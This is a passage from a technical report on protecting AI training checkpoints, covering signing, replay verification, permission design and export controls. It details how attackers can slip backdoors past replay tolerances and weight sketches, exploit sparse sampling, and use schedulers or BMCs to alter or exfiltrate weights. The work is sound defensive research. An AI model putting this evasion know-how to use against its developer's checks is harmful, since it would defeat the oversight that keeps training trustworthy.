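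Spoczynski and Melara give inconsistent estimates of how long SHA-256 hashing takes on a CPU. They estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed, hashing a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds, but elsewhere they write that it can take several minutes.

| Basis | Speed per machine | Time for 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 2 GB per second | 7 seconds |
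| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest function on a CPU | 0.25 GB per second | 57 seconds |
| Spoczynski and Melara, estimate for 10,000 models | 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Gan and Ghodsi, SHA-3 on one GPU (inferred) | 66 GB per second | 0.2 seconds |

Even a 57-second hash would rarely slow training down, because with asynchronous saving the machines can hash the copy in their ordinary memory while the GPUs continue. Writing 14 TB at the 40 GB per second that Lablup's storage averaged takes 350 seconds, so hashing would finish long before the write. The main drawback is the processor time it uses. A developer that saves to memory at every 20-second step could not hash every save at the slowest hashing speed, but it could sign only the checkpoints that go to permanent storage.

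In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google preferred signing every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines, so that an attacker who interrupted the job could not make it restart from a corrupted checkpoint. But their software left checkpoint signing off by default because it could slow the job down.

Parallel hashing has since reduced the time needed to hash large checkpoints. According to Sigstore's documentation for *model_signing.hashing*, hashing is still expected to be the slowest part of signing, but the software can split large files into pieces and hash them at the same time. Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, increased the default piece size from about 1 MB to 1 GB, which made hashing 5% to 87% faster and shrank the manifest, which has an entry for each piece, by 99.9%. For a 14 TB checkpoint, the change cuts the manifest from 14 million entries to 14,000.

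### When the files change for good reasons

A file's hash depends on its exact bytes, so it can change when software rearranges the weights without altering them. For example, if a training run moves from 1,000 machines to 800, the software divides the same weights into different shards (called resharding), and every shard's hash may change. Other conversions change the weights themselves, such as rounding them to 16 bits.

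One solution is to hash each table of numbers, or tensor, separately from the files that contain it. The hash should also cover the tensor's name, shape and number type.

| Operation | File hashes | Tensor hashes | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Same | Same | Compare file hashes |
| Resharding | Change | Same | Compare tensor hashes |
| Moving weights from pickle to safetensors | Change | Same | Compare tensor hashes |
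| Rounding from 32 to 16 bits | Change | Change | Repeat the rounding, or rely on a signed record |
| Fine-tuning some layers | Change | Change only in those layers | Compare the untouched layers |

Gan and Ghodsi's method can compute a hash for each layer. Sigstore's *model_signing* can hash only whole files or pieces of files, though its developers mention hashing tensors as a future possibility.

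In a large run, a tensor may be spread over many machines, none of which can hash it alone. Gan and Ghodsi use a method called lattice hashing that could help. It divides the data into blocks and adds up their hashes:

H = h(1, b₁) + h(2, b₂) + … + h(n, bₙ) mod q

Here bᵢ is the i-th block, h is an ordinary hash function with a long output, and the addition works on many short numbers at once, each modulo q. The order of addition doesn't matter, so each machine can add up its own blocks and pass on one subtotal. The total would be the same for 1,000 machines as for 800, as long as the blocks and their numbering stay fixed. Gan and Ghodsi use this property for shuffled training data, not resharding. The sum has to be long enough to make it hard for an attacker to find several altered blocks whose changes cancel out. Standard versions use about 2 KB, while Gan and Ghodsi use 64 bytes, which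 looks too short for this purpose.

When a conversion changes the weights, the developer needs a signed record of the hashes of the old and new manifests, the version of the conversion program, and its settings. This record is only as trustworthy as the machine that did the conversion. A compromised converter, like the one HiddenLayer demonstrated on Hugging Face's site, could sign a backdoored model. Simple rounding always gives the same result, so a second machine can repeat it and compare hashes. Some quantization methods give slightly different results on different hardware, which makes an exact comparison harder.

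Tests can also catch conversion errors. One test in *Plumbline* (2026), a set of checks for training software, trains a model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, exports it, and checks that the exported weights equal those in the original checkpoint. Another compares the answers of a server running the exported model with those of the same server running the original. These tests would expose a bug in the converter, but an attacker who tampers only with the real conversion could still pass them.

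### Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing

The main public standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains a list of every file in the model with its hash, and a signature over the whole list. The developer can sign with an ordinary secret key, a company certificate, or Sigstore.

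Sigstore removes the need to keep a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in an append-only log. If an insider signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, but someone has to look for it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for unexpected entries. Old entries remain valid, so the log does not replace a rollback counter. A frontier laboratory also would not want to publish a log entry for every save of a secret run, but model-signing 1.1.0 and later can use a private Sigstore service or a key on a hardware device.

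The software became stable in April 2025, and version 1.1.1 followed that October, although its package listing still has the status "Alpha". In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, a security specialist at OpenAI who leads the foundation's working group on AI, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that version 1.2 was due soon. Version 2 would combine many signed statements in one file, including statements that one model is a quantized version of another. The group had not settled on a format. One proposal would put each statement on a separate line, but an attacker could then delete a line.

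Several companies use OMS for finished models. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalog, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and data, signs models on upload. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce tools for signing and verifying models on its cluster software. Support for verifying checkpoints when a training run restarts is less developed. In 2024, Google planned to build signing into training software, but in the OpenSSF interview two years later, Maruseac still described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, as future work.

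The libraries that save and load checkpoints mainly guard against accidents, so developers have to add signature checks to them. Orbax, the usual choice for JAX, writes to a temporary folder and renames it when the save is complete, so that a job doesn't load a half-written checkpoint. PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint keeps an index of which tensor is in which file. In its 2025 versions this index was a pickle file, so the signature check has to cover it as well as the tensor files. Some storage formats add simple checksums, which catch disk errors but not tampering, because an attacker can calculate a new checksum for the altered file.

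OMS could cover the saved files of any of these libraries. It has no built-in fields for the step, save number or previous manifest, but a developer can put these in an extra file in the checkpoint's folder, and the signature will cover that file too. The rollback counter still needs a separate service.

### Changes before signing, and stolen keys

If the weights are already wrong when the job hashes them, the job will sign the wrong weights. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for locating faults in pre-training, therefore distinguishes the latest checkpoint from the latest verified one. It verifies a checkpoint by repeating some of the computation to test the checkpoint's numbers. After silent data corruption, it restarts training from the latest verified checkpoint.

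Hashes can also help before a checkpoint is saved. Replicas of a model should hold identical weights after each update, so a difference between their hashes points to a fault in one of them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes hash checks during training as important for catching silent corruption from defective GPUs, and the checks also exposed software bugs that made replicas drift apart. The same checks could catch an attacker who alters one machine's memory. They would miss altered training code that affects all replicas equally, which could include some of the sabotage alleged at ByteDance.

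A thief with the signing key can put a valid signature on an altered checkpoint. The key is safest in a device that signs manifests without releasing the key. Gan and Ghodsi's software copies the key into GPU memory to sign faster, which exposes it to anyone who can read that memory. The time saved is negligible because each checkpoint needs only one signature. A stolen key is less useful if the counter service has already stored the hash of the genuine manifest, because the thief would then have to get a forged manifest accepted as the next save before the real job submits its own.

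## How can the training between two checkpoints be verified?

Checking a signed manifest won't detect weights that were already wrong when the job saved them, and there is no reference hash to compare them with because the weights change at every step. The only way to find out what the weights should be after step 1,001 is to compute that step from the weights at step 1,000.

Engineers can check a stretch of training by doing it again, a method called replay:

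1. Load the earlier checkpoint, including the optimizer state, step count and random-number state.
2. Run an approved copy of the training code on the recorded batches, in the recorded order.
3. Compare the result with the later checkpoint.

Replay therefore needs the full checkpoint and not just the weights, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026).

Most research on replay assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train a model and doesn't trust the company. A developer checking its own run has an easier task because it already has the code and data, and it can replay the training steps on machines that a suspected intruder or insider can't reach.

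### Why an honest replay can give a different answer

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 10,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 10,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 10,000, and adding the second 4 gives 10,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 10,000 + 8 rounds to 10,010.

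A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can change the rounded result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of discrepancies. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same starting value. Each discrepancy is tiny, but the next step starts from slightly different weights, so two honest runs gradually diverge.

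A deterministic calculation gives the same bits every time on the same kind of machine. Donaghy and colleagues call a calculation reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. Determinism adds much less overhead. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using matching hardware and software, and every bit agreed. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Deterministic training with the necessary records took 13% longer for a 7-billion-weight model on texts of 512 tokens, and 50% longer on texts of 2,048 tokens.

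*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a lower overhead, 1.6% to 8.2%, for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight GPUs. It attributes most of this overhead to the attention calculation, which relates the words of a text to each other. That fits the steep rise in overhead with text length in Xia and colleagues' results, so better attention software may reduce the overhead. In large clusters, however, deterministic settings can also reduce communication speed by 64% to 89% when several GPUs share the work of a single layer.

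Making training reproducible across different types of hardware slows it far more. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 GPUs for about 28 days. Anyone can replay any step of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary CPU and get identical bits, but training was about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch. A frontier developer would probably not accept that slowdown, and it doesn't need to, because it can replay steps on the same type of GPU it trained on. ByteDance's engineers already check that a restarted run repeats its loss curve bit for bit, which suggests that determinism is practical for at least some large runs.

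### Tolerances and how attackers use them

If training isn't deterministic, the verifier has to accept small differences between the recorded weights and the replayed ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) takes this approach. The trainer keeps regular checkpoints and a record of the data and settings, and the verifier replays selected updates. It accepts an update if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a threshold, δ. To save work, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger who skips the real training will have to make large updates.

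A forger can avoid big jumps in the weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) analyzes forged records in which the updates are close to zero, so the replayed weights land within the threshold almost automatically. An attacker can also accumulate small errors by shifting the weights by slightly less than δ in each interval, because each replay starts from the checkpoint that was already shifted. Finally, a distance reduces billions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can pass the same test.

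In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using a form of proof-of-learning to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally record snapshots of the weights, developers would have to show what training produced them, and governments would track the chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then looked for a way to check the training data with less computation. A model temporarily retains recent training examples better than others, so its checkpoints should show traces of the declared data in the declared order.

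Those traces remain even if the trainer secretly adds more data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect such additions. Su and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who pushed Qwen3-4B toward chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check.

Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, uses a tighter tolerance. The customer first publishes the starting model, the data, the training settings and the permitted differences. The provider trains the model, keeps a checkpoint every s steps, and commits to all the checkpoints with a Merkle root. After that commitment, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay.

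At the end of an interval, the committee has two versions of the weights, the provider's and its own. It calculates a gradient from each on the same batch and compares the gradients number by number. It then checks the differences against limits at 23 percentiles, because an average could mask a large change to a few weights. The limits are based on the differences measured when honest training was replayed on different GPUs, multiplied by three as a safety margin. When Su and colleagues applied these limits to settings they had not been calibrated for, the committee wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

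The committee caught every skipped batch, outdated gradient, undeclared drop in precision and altered input in the intervals it replayed. Su and colleagues then tested an attacker that knew all the limits and pushed the model toward wrong answers as hard as it could while staying within them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Steps between checkpoints | Distance between weights, ResNet-152 | Distance between weights, Qwen3-4B | OVIG, both models |
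|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Honest replays drift further apart over longer intervals, so a distance threshold has to grow, which lets an attacker change more without being detected. OVIG's limits stayed tight enough even at 2,000 steps. But OVIG does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, which is an obvious place to tamper with a stored checkpoint.

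### How much to replay

Replaying a whole run would double its cost, so a verifier usually checks only part of it. Proof-of-learning picks the largest updates, while OVIG and most other recent systems rely on random samples. If each update has a probability p of being replayed, and k updates are bad, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Bad updates | Chance of detection at p = 1% | At p = 5% | At p = 10% |
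|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Replaying a sample of intervals works well against an attacker who has to interfere many times, but badly against one who needs to interfere only once. OVIG's 0% attacker success rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. In Su and colleagues' cost estimate, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and the committee replays 25 of them. The ten manipulations in their benchmark test each took 100 steps, so an attacker could fit one into a single interval and escape detection 95% of the time.

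Su and colleagues compensate for this by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, which it loses if the committee finds a bad interval. The deposit may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it would not deter an intruder, who has no deposit to lose.

With five committee members, the checks add 14.3% to the computation. The provider has to store 46 GiB of evidence, compared with 91 TiB if it kept a checkpoint for every step. These figures are for fine-tuning only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights.

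The spacing of checkpoints also affects how much computing it takes to check a sample of steps. If a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one random step means replaying about 50 steps on average to reach it. Checking 1% of the steps separately would then take about half as much computing as the original run. Replaying 1% of the intervals between checkpoints from start to finish checks the same number of steps with only 1% of the original run's computing.

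Xia and colleagues built a system that ranks training steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the update, then takes most of the steps it checks from the top 15%. In two tests where the attacker had quadrupled the learning rate at a few steps, this cut checking time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform sampling at the same chance of hitting a bad step. When the attacker had skipped updates instead, the ranking missed all of them and checking took 38% longer. A careful attacker would try to make tampered steps look ordinary, so a developer should still choose a good part of its sample at random.

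### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system replays steps during training, while the state from before each replayed step is still available, so it doesn't have to work forward from an old checkpoint. They designed it to let researchers prove what data they trained on, but the same records can expose tampering with the weights.

For every step, the system writes a record in this order:

1. Before the update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the data batch.
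2. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer hash.
3. It derives a random number from these entries and the previous record. With p = 1%, about one step in a hundred comes up for replay.
4. If the step comes up, the system repeats it and compares the weight fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the system will check it. Each record contains a digital signature and a hash of the previous record. The system replaces each signing key after one use, so a later key can't sign a new version of an old record.

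Hashing all the weights at every step can be slow. When Donaghy and colleagues did it on CPUs, it added about 6 seconds to each step. Liu and Sharma use a smaller fingerprint called a sketch. They multiply each weight matrix W by a fixed, narrow matrix Q with random, perpendicular columns, and hash the product WQ. The product is much smaller than W, but a random change to W almost always alters it.

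The optimizer state gets a different hash, which uses fresh secret random numbers in each round. Two different states have a probability of at most one half of producing the same result in one round, and at most 2^−T of doing so in all T rounds. For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. By replaying 1% of updates, the system almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough for an effective poisoning attack. The detection rates closely matched the theory. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run. An attacker who put it all in one batch would face only a 1% chance of that batch being replayed, though a single update might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

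The weakest part is the program that writes and signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect it with obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that its owner can't easily extract the keys or change what it does. They assume the obfuscation works, and tested it by having an AI model, Kimi K3, try for eight hours to forge a valid record. It failed, but a state or a determined insider could put in far more effort, and Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit. A developer checking its own run could avoid much of this problem by giving the signing program and its keys to a separate team on separate hardware.

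### Why a swapped checkpoint breaks the chain

Sampling is necessary when an attacker interferes with the calculation inside a step. Replacing the weights between two steps should be visible in the records without any replay. In this example, each letter stands for the fingerprint of one set of weights:

| Record | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | A | B |
| Step 1,001 | B | C |
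| Step 1,002 | X | Y |

Step 1,002 should have started from C. The verifier compares every neighboring pair of records, so it finds the mismatch even if nobody replays these steps. The attacker can't correct the old entry without breaking the signed chain.

This protection has a gap in theory, because a sketch doesn't capture every possible change. Take the kind of edit that ROME makes, which adds uvᵀ to a matrix W. The sketch becomes

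(W + uvᵀ)Q = WQ + u(vᵀQ)

If v is perpendicular to every column of Q, the last term is zero and the sketch stays the same. Q is in the public record, so an attacker can look for such a v. Liu and Sharma prove that a hidden change must touch many weights in each row it affects, but such a change can still easily escape detection. If it alters 0.1% of the model's weights, checking one random weight has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and only if the step is replayed. With a replay probability of p = 1%, the overall chance of detection is 1 in 100,000, far below the 1% that the sampling formula gives for one bad update.

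The sketch did better in practice. Liu and Sharma trained altered versions of a model with 100 million weights, restricting the changes to directions that the sketch should miss, and the sketch still detected every version they report. Rounding probably helped, since it usually keeps the changes from cancelling out exactly in the stored numbers.

Restarts are a more practical problem. Liu and Sharma's rules reject a run that breaks off, so that a cheater can't keep retrying until the random checks miss the cheating, and they include no procedure for resuming one. But frontier runs often break off, and a job would load a tampered file when it restarts. A developer could put the last record's hash into the checkpoint's signed manifest and make the first record after the restart continue from it. The manifest's full hashes would protect the stored file, including against changes that the sketch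 would miss, and the chain of records would cover the weights in memory.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. An outside inspector could use one to confirm, without seeing the weights or the data, that a developer followed the declared training procedure. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights.

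*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that proving one LoRA step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights currently takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take about four weeks. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

Proofs are slow partly because they use whole-number arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers, while GPUs are built for 16-bit calculations. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, the prover works through one layer at a time and allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. Existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the training step, which differs slightly from what the GPUs computed.

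Peigné and colleagues think a different design could work for frontier training. The developer would record hashes of intermediate results, devices on the network would independently record the traffic between machines, and proofs would cover only random samples of the GPUs' arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues estimate this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Nobody has built it yet. The researchers list 13 open problems and expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months. The design doesn't cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which many frontier models use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively chooses replay on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

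A developer checking its own training has little need for such proofs, because it doesn't have to hide the weights from itself. It can replay the training and get the same answer with much less computing.

### What replay cannot catch

Replay shows that the training followed the record, so it can't detect a problem that is in the record. If an attacker adds poisoned text to the training data and the developer records that text, the replay trains on it too and reproduces the backdoor. Xia and colleagues exclude this attack from *ReplayAudit*'s scope. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that an audit can't remove a model's biases, though it does show investigators exactly which data to search for the source of those biases.

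If the job ran malicious code, a replay that uses the same code will repeat the sabotage. The developer has to replay the training with a version of the code that other people have reviewed. A difference in the results can then reveal that the job ran something else.

The starting checkpoint may also already contain a backdoor, in which case every later step can be computed correctly from compromised weights. Liu and Sharma's guarantees apply from a starting state that the verifier has, and they don't cover whether that state is clean. A developer can trace a pre-training run back to its random initial weights, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually can't.

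### From small models to frontier runs

| System | Largest model tested | What training changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, *ReplayAudit* | 14 billion weights | Small LoRA matrices |
| Su and colleagues, OVIG cost estimate | 4 billion | 25 million weights |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | The whole model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | The whole model |

A model with a trillion weights is about 500 times as large as the one Liu and Sharma tested, and it trains on tens of thousands of GPUs instead of two. Their 19% overhead could shrink or grow at that size. If it stayed the same, it would add $19 million to a $100 million run.

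Failures also make large runs harder to repeat. In Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, training continues when one replica of the model drops out, so fewer replicas contribute to the next gradient. An exact replay would need a record of which replicas took part in each step and the order in which the cluster added their gradients.

Replay at that scale also needs a lot of hardware. In Meta's design, full checkpoints are 33 minutes apart. Replaying one interval would occupy the whole cluster for another 33 minutes, or a single replica's GPUs for about 5 to 11 hours. Replaying 1% of the intervals in a 90-day run would take the full cluster about 22 hours, and an attacker who had altered only one interval would still have a 99% chance of going undetected.

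## Who should be able to read, write and delete checkpoints?

Replaying a sample of a large run will usually miss a single altered interval, so developers also need to limit who can alter a checkpoint. The usual principle is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires, and only while the task lasts.

Many storage systems treat creating, overwriting and deleting files as one permission, "write". For checkpoints, it helps to separate the three, because each allows different damage.

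| Permission | What someone could do by misusing it |
|---|---|
| Read | Steal the model, or study it to prepare a backdoor |
| Create | Add a backdoored checkpoint or a file with hidden code, or fill up the storage |
| Overwrite | Replace a good checkpoint with an altered or older one |
| Delete | Destroy the run's progress, or the copies that investigators would need |
| Sign | Make an altered checkpoint pass verification |
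| Export | Move the model to a place where the developer can't protect it |

Permission to write checkpoints to storage is especially dangerous when combined with the ability to get them signed, because someone with both can tamper with a checkpoint and still pass the check. If they can write files but can't get them signed, the checking program will reject the files. Someone who can sign but can't write to storage can't put an altered file where the job will load it.

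### Dividing the permissions

The table shows one workable way to divide permissions, based on what each role does with checkpoints. The restart service is the program that restarts a job after a failure, and the release manager decides which finished model goes to users.

| Role | Read | Create | Overwrite | Delete | Sign | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | The checkpoint it resumes from | New checkpoints of its own run | No | No | Can request a signature | No |
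| Restart service | Manifests only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluator | Weights of assigned checkpoints, through a program that runs the model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Researcher | Weights approved for a project, inside the cluster | New checkpoints in the project's storage | No | Only the project's own checkpoints | No | Can request |
| Release manager | Manifests and test results | No | No | No | Can approve a release, with a second person | Can request |
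| Storage administrator | File names and sizes | No | No | Expired checkpoints, with a second person | No | No |
| Recovery team | Checkpoints of the affected run, during an incident | Restored copies under new names | No | No | Can request a return to an earlier step, with a second person | No |

Routine deletion should be automatic. A run that writes 1.5 petabytes of checkpoints a day has to delete most of them, and there are too many for a person to approve each deletion. A cleanup program could keep everything from the last three days and one checkpoint from each earlier day. The storage administrator would need a second person's approval to change this rule or to delete anything by hand. Immutable storage can also prevent checkpoints from being deleted before they reach a minimum age.

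### Creating without overwriting

A training job has no reason to overwrite an old checkpoint, because every save records a new state and can have a new name. If the job can't alter existing files and an attacker takes it over at save 121, every checkpoint from then on is suspect, but saves 1 to 120 remain intact. An attacker who could overwrite files could damage those 120 as well, leaving the developer with no trustworthy checkpoint to restore.

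Ordinary storage doesn't always make this distinction. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that many AI data centers keep large amounts of data in object storage, which has only two basic operations, PUT and GET. In most such systems, a PUT to an existing name replaces the old object, so anyone who can create objects can also overwrite them, unless the storage refuses names that are already in use. Google's cloud storage separates the two by requiring permission to delete in order to replace an object.

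If the cluster fails partway through a save, some of the file names will already be taken when the restarted job reaches the same step again. Adding a session number to each name avoids the collision, and the cleanup program can remove the incomplete files later.

Training software often also keeps a small file that names the latest checkpoint, and updates that file at every save. Anyone who can change this file can cause a rollback, so the developer should rely on the counter service instead.

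### An automatic restart, step by step

Suppose a GPU fails at step 12,050, and the last complete checkpoint is save 120, from step 12,000. In a well-designed system, the restart could go like this:

| What happens | Identity that acts | Credential | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed job stops and its credentials become invalid | Restart service | A one-hour token for stopping and starting this run | Time, failed machine, reason |
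| A new job starts on healthy machines | Restart service, through the scheduler | The same token | Machines and code version |
| The new job proves which machines and code it is using | Training job | A hardware-backed identity, exchanged for a one-hour token to read save 120 | Result of the identity check |
| The checking program finds the latest manifest | Checking program | A one-hour token to read the counter service | Save number and manifest hash |
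| The machines read the shards and check their hashes | Checking program, on the job's machines | The token for save 120 | Amount read by each machine, and the result |
| Training resumes at step 12,001 | Training job | A renewable one-hour token to create new checkpoints | First step and its loss |
| The job finishes save 121 and submits its manifest | Signing service | A secret key that stays in a hardware device | Save number, manifest hash, requesting job |

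The restart service only needs a run's identifier to start it, so it never reads the weights. An intruder who controls the service can disrupt training but can't use its credentials to steal the model. The training job has no permanent password, so an intruder can't find one in its configuration files.

A short-lived credential offers limited protection if someone steals it while it still works. An hour is a reasonable lifetime, since loading took 33 minutes on average in the Solar Open run. But within an hour, a thief could copy all the weights to another machine in the cluster, or send nearly all of a 4-bit version out over a 1-gigabit internet connection.

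The credential's short lifetime mainly protects against someone who later finds it in a log or on a discarded disk. To limit what a thief can do with a credential that is still valid, the developer can make it work only from the machines in the job and only for save 120.

The log can reveal extra reads. If the checkpoint is 14 TB and the machines normally read each shard once, a total of 16 TB means that something read another 2 TB, the size of the 16-bit weights. An alert could reach the security team while the thief is still sending the data out.

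Requiring a person to approve every restart would be expensive. Llama 3's training had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average. If each restart waited ten minutes for approval, the cluster would be idle for about 5% of the run, which would cost roughly $40,000 a day for 16,384 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Approvers would also soon stop reading the requests, because they would get about eight identical ones a day.

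### Exporting weights

Exporting weights is rarer. A developer might need to send a model to a cloud company that will serve it, or to an outside organization that will test it. An export is also harder to undo, because the developer can't be sure of getting the copy back, so it should require approval from two or more people (multi-party authorization).

Anyone who wants to send a checkpoint elsewhere should submit a request with the checkpoint's hash, the destination, the purpose and an expiry date. Without the hash, the requester could get approval for a small test model and then send a different one. Two other people, preferably from different teams, review the request. A program then encrypts the weights for the approved destination and sends them, so that no individual holds a readable copy.

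Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization before a developer deploys a model to users. They also recommend an independent check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and a record of who approved it, what tests it went through and how it should behave. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions, because a developer could otherwise deploy the wrong model by accident.

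A simple calculation shows why a second person helps. Suppose n people can export weights, and each has a probability q of becoming a thief, or losing control of their account to one, in a given year. If one person is enough, the chance that a theft is possible is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an export takes two people, the chance is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

For 100 people and q = 0.1%, the risk falls from 9.5% to 0.46%, or to about a twentieth of its original level. This calculation assumes that the accounts fail independently, which is optimistic. An intruder who can take over one employee's laptop may be able to take over another's, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

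Senior managers can undermine the rule as well. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They also see a risk in junior researchers, who have direct access to weights and attract less attention. So no single person, whatever their rank, should be able to override the approval system. Changing the list of approvers should also require several people, since otherwise one administrator could add two fake approvers.

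### Who holds the signing key

A security team separate from the storage administrators should run the hardware device that holds the signing key, because anyone who controlled both the storage and the key could alter a checkpoint and sign the result. The device should sign a manifest only if the request comes from the registered job and has the next save number. An intruder in the job itself could still get a bad checkpoint signed, so replay remains useful.

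The developer also needs a backup in case the device breaks. One person with a copy of the key could forge signatures, so the backup should be split. In Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method for this, the key is a number S, and the developer picks a random number a to define a line:

y = S + ax (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Three custodians each receive one point on the line, for x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can work out the line and find S, its value at x = 0. A single point fits every possible value of S equally well, so one custodian alone learns nothing about S. When two custodians restore the key, they should do it inside a new hardware device, because otherwise the complete key would exist in an ordinary computer's memory.

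### Getting around file permissions

Permissions protect a file only if an attacker can't take control of the system that enforces them. Clusters use a scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, to decide which program runs on which machine and under which identity. Someone who controls the scheduler can run their own program under the training job's identity, which gives it access to the checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could exploit scheduling interfaces to manipulate weights.

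In Kubernetes, a user who can start a program in one namespace, or section of the cluster, can normally run it under any service identity in that namespace. Even an ordinary user may therefore be able to run programs under the training job's identity. To prevent this, that identity needs its own namespace, where only the restart service can start programs. Researchers should also be able to stop only their own jobs. This limit might have hindered the former ByteDance intern who admitted stopping a colleague's jobs.

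An administrator with full control of a training machine can read its memory, which contains the weights in usable form during training. Encrypting the stored files helps against a storage administrator if another team holds the decryption keys, but it doesn't help against the administrator of the machine that decrypts them. Weights can also remain in GPU memory after a job ends. Guo and Tomlinson note that if nobody clears that memory, the next user may be able to read what is left.

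The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to restart and repair the server remotely, even when the main system has crashed. A BMC can change startup settings and install firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. An attacker who controls it could start the server with their own operating system, which would ignore the existing file permissions on the local disks.

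Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), including insecure interfaces that gave attackers full remote access. An attacker who compromises a BMC can also sometimes alter the startup firmware, and those changes can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend two defenses against these attacks. A hardware root of trust is a fixed component that checks firmware and other software before they run. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's administrators. Developers can also put the controllers on an isolated network and restrict access to them as tightly as access to the weights. Banning administrators from reading checkpoint files achieves little if they can restart any server from a disk they supply.

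### AI agents as users

AI agents now do some of the work for which people are given access to training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

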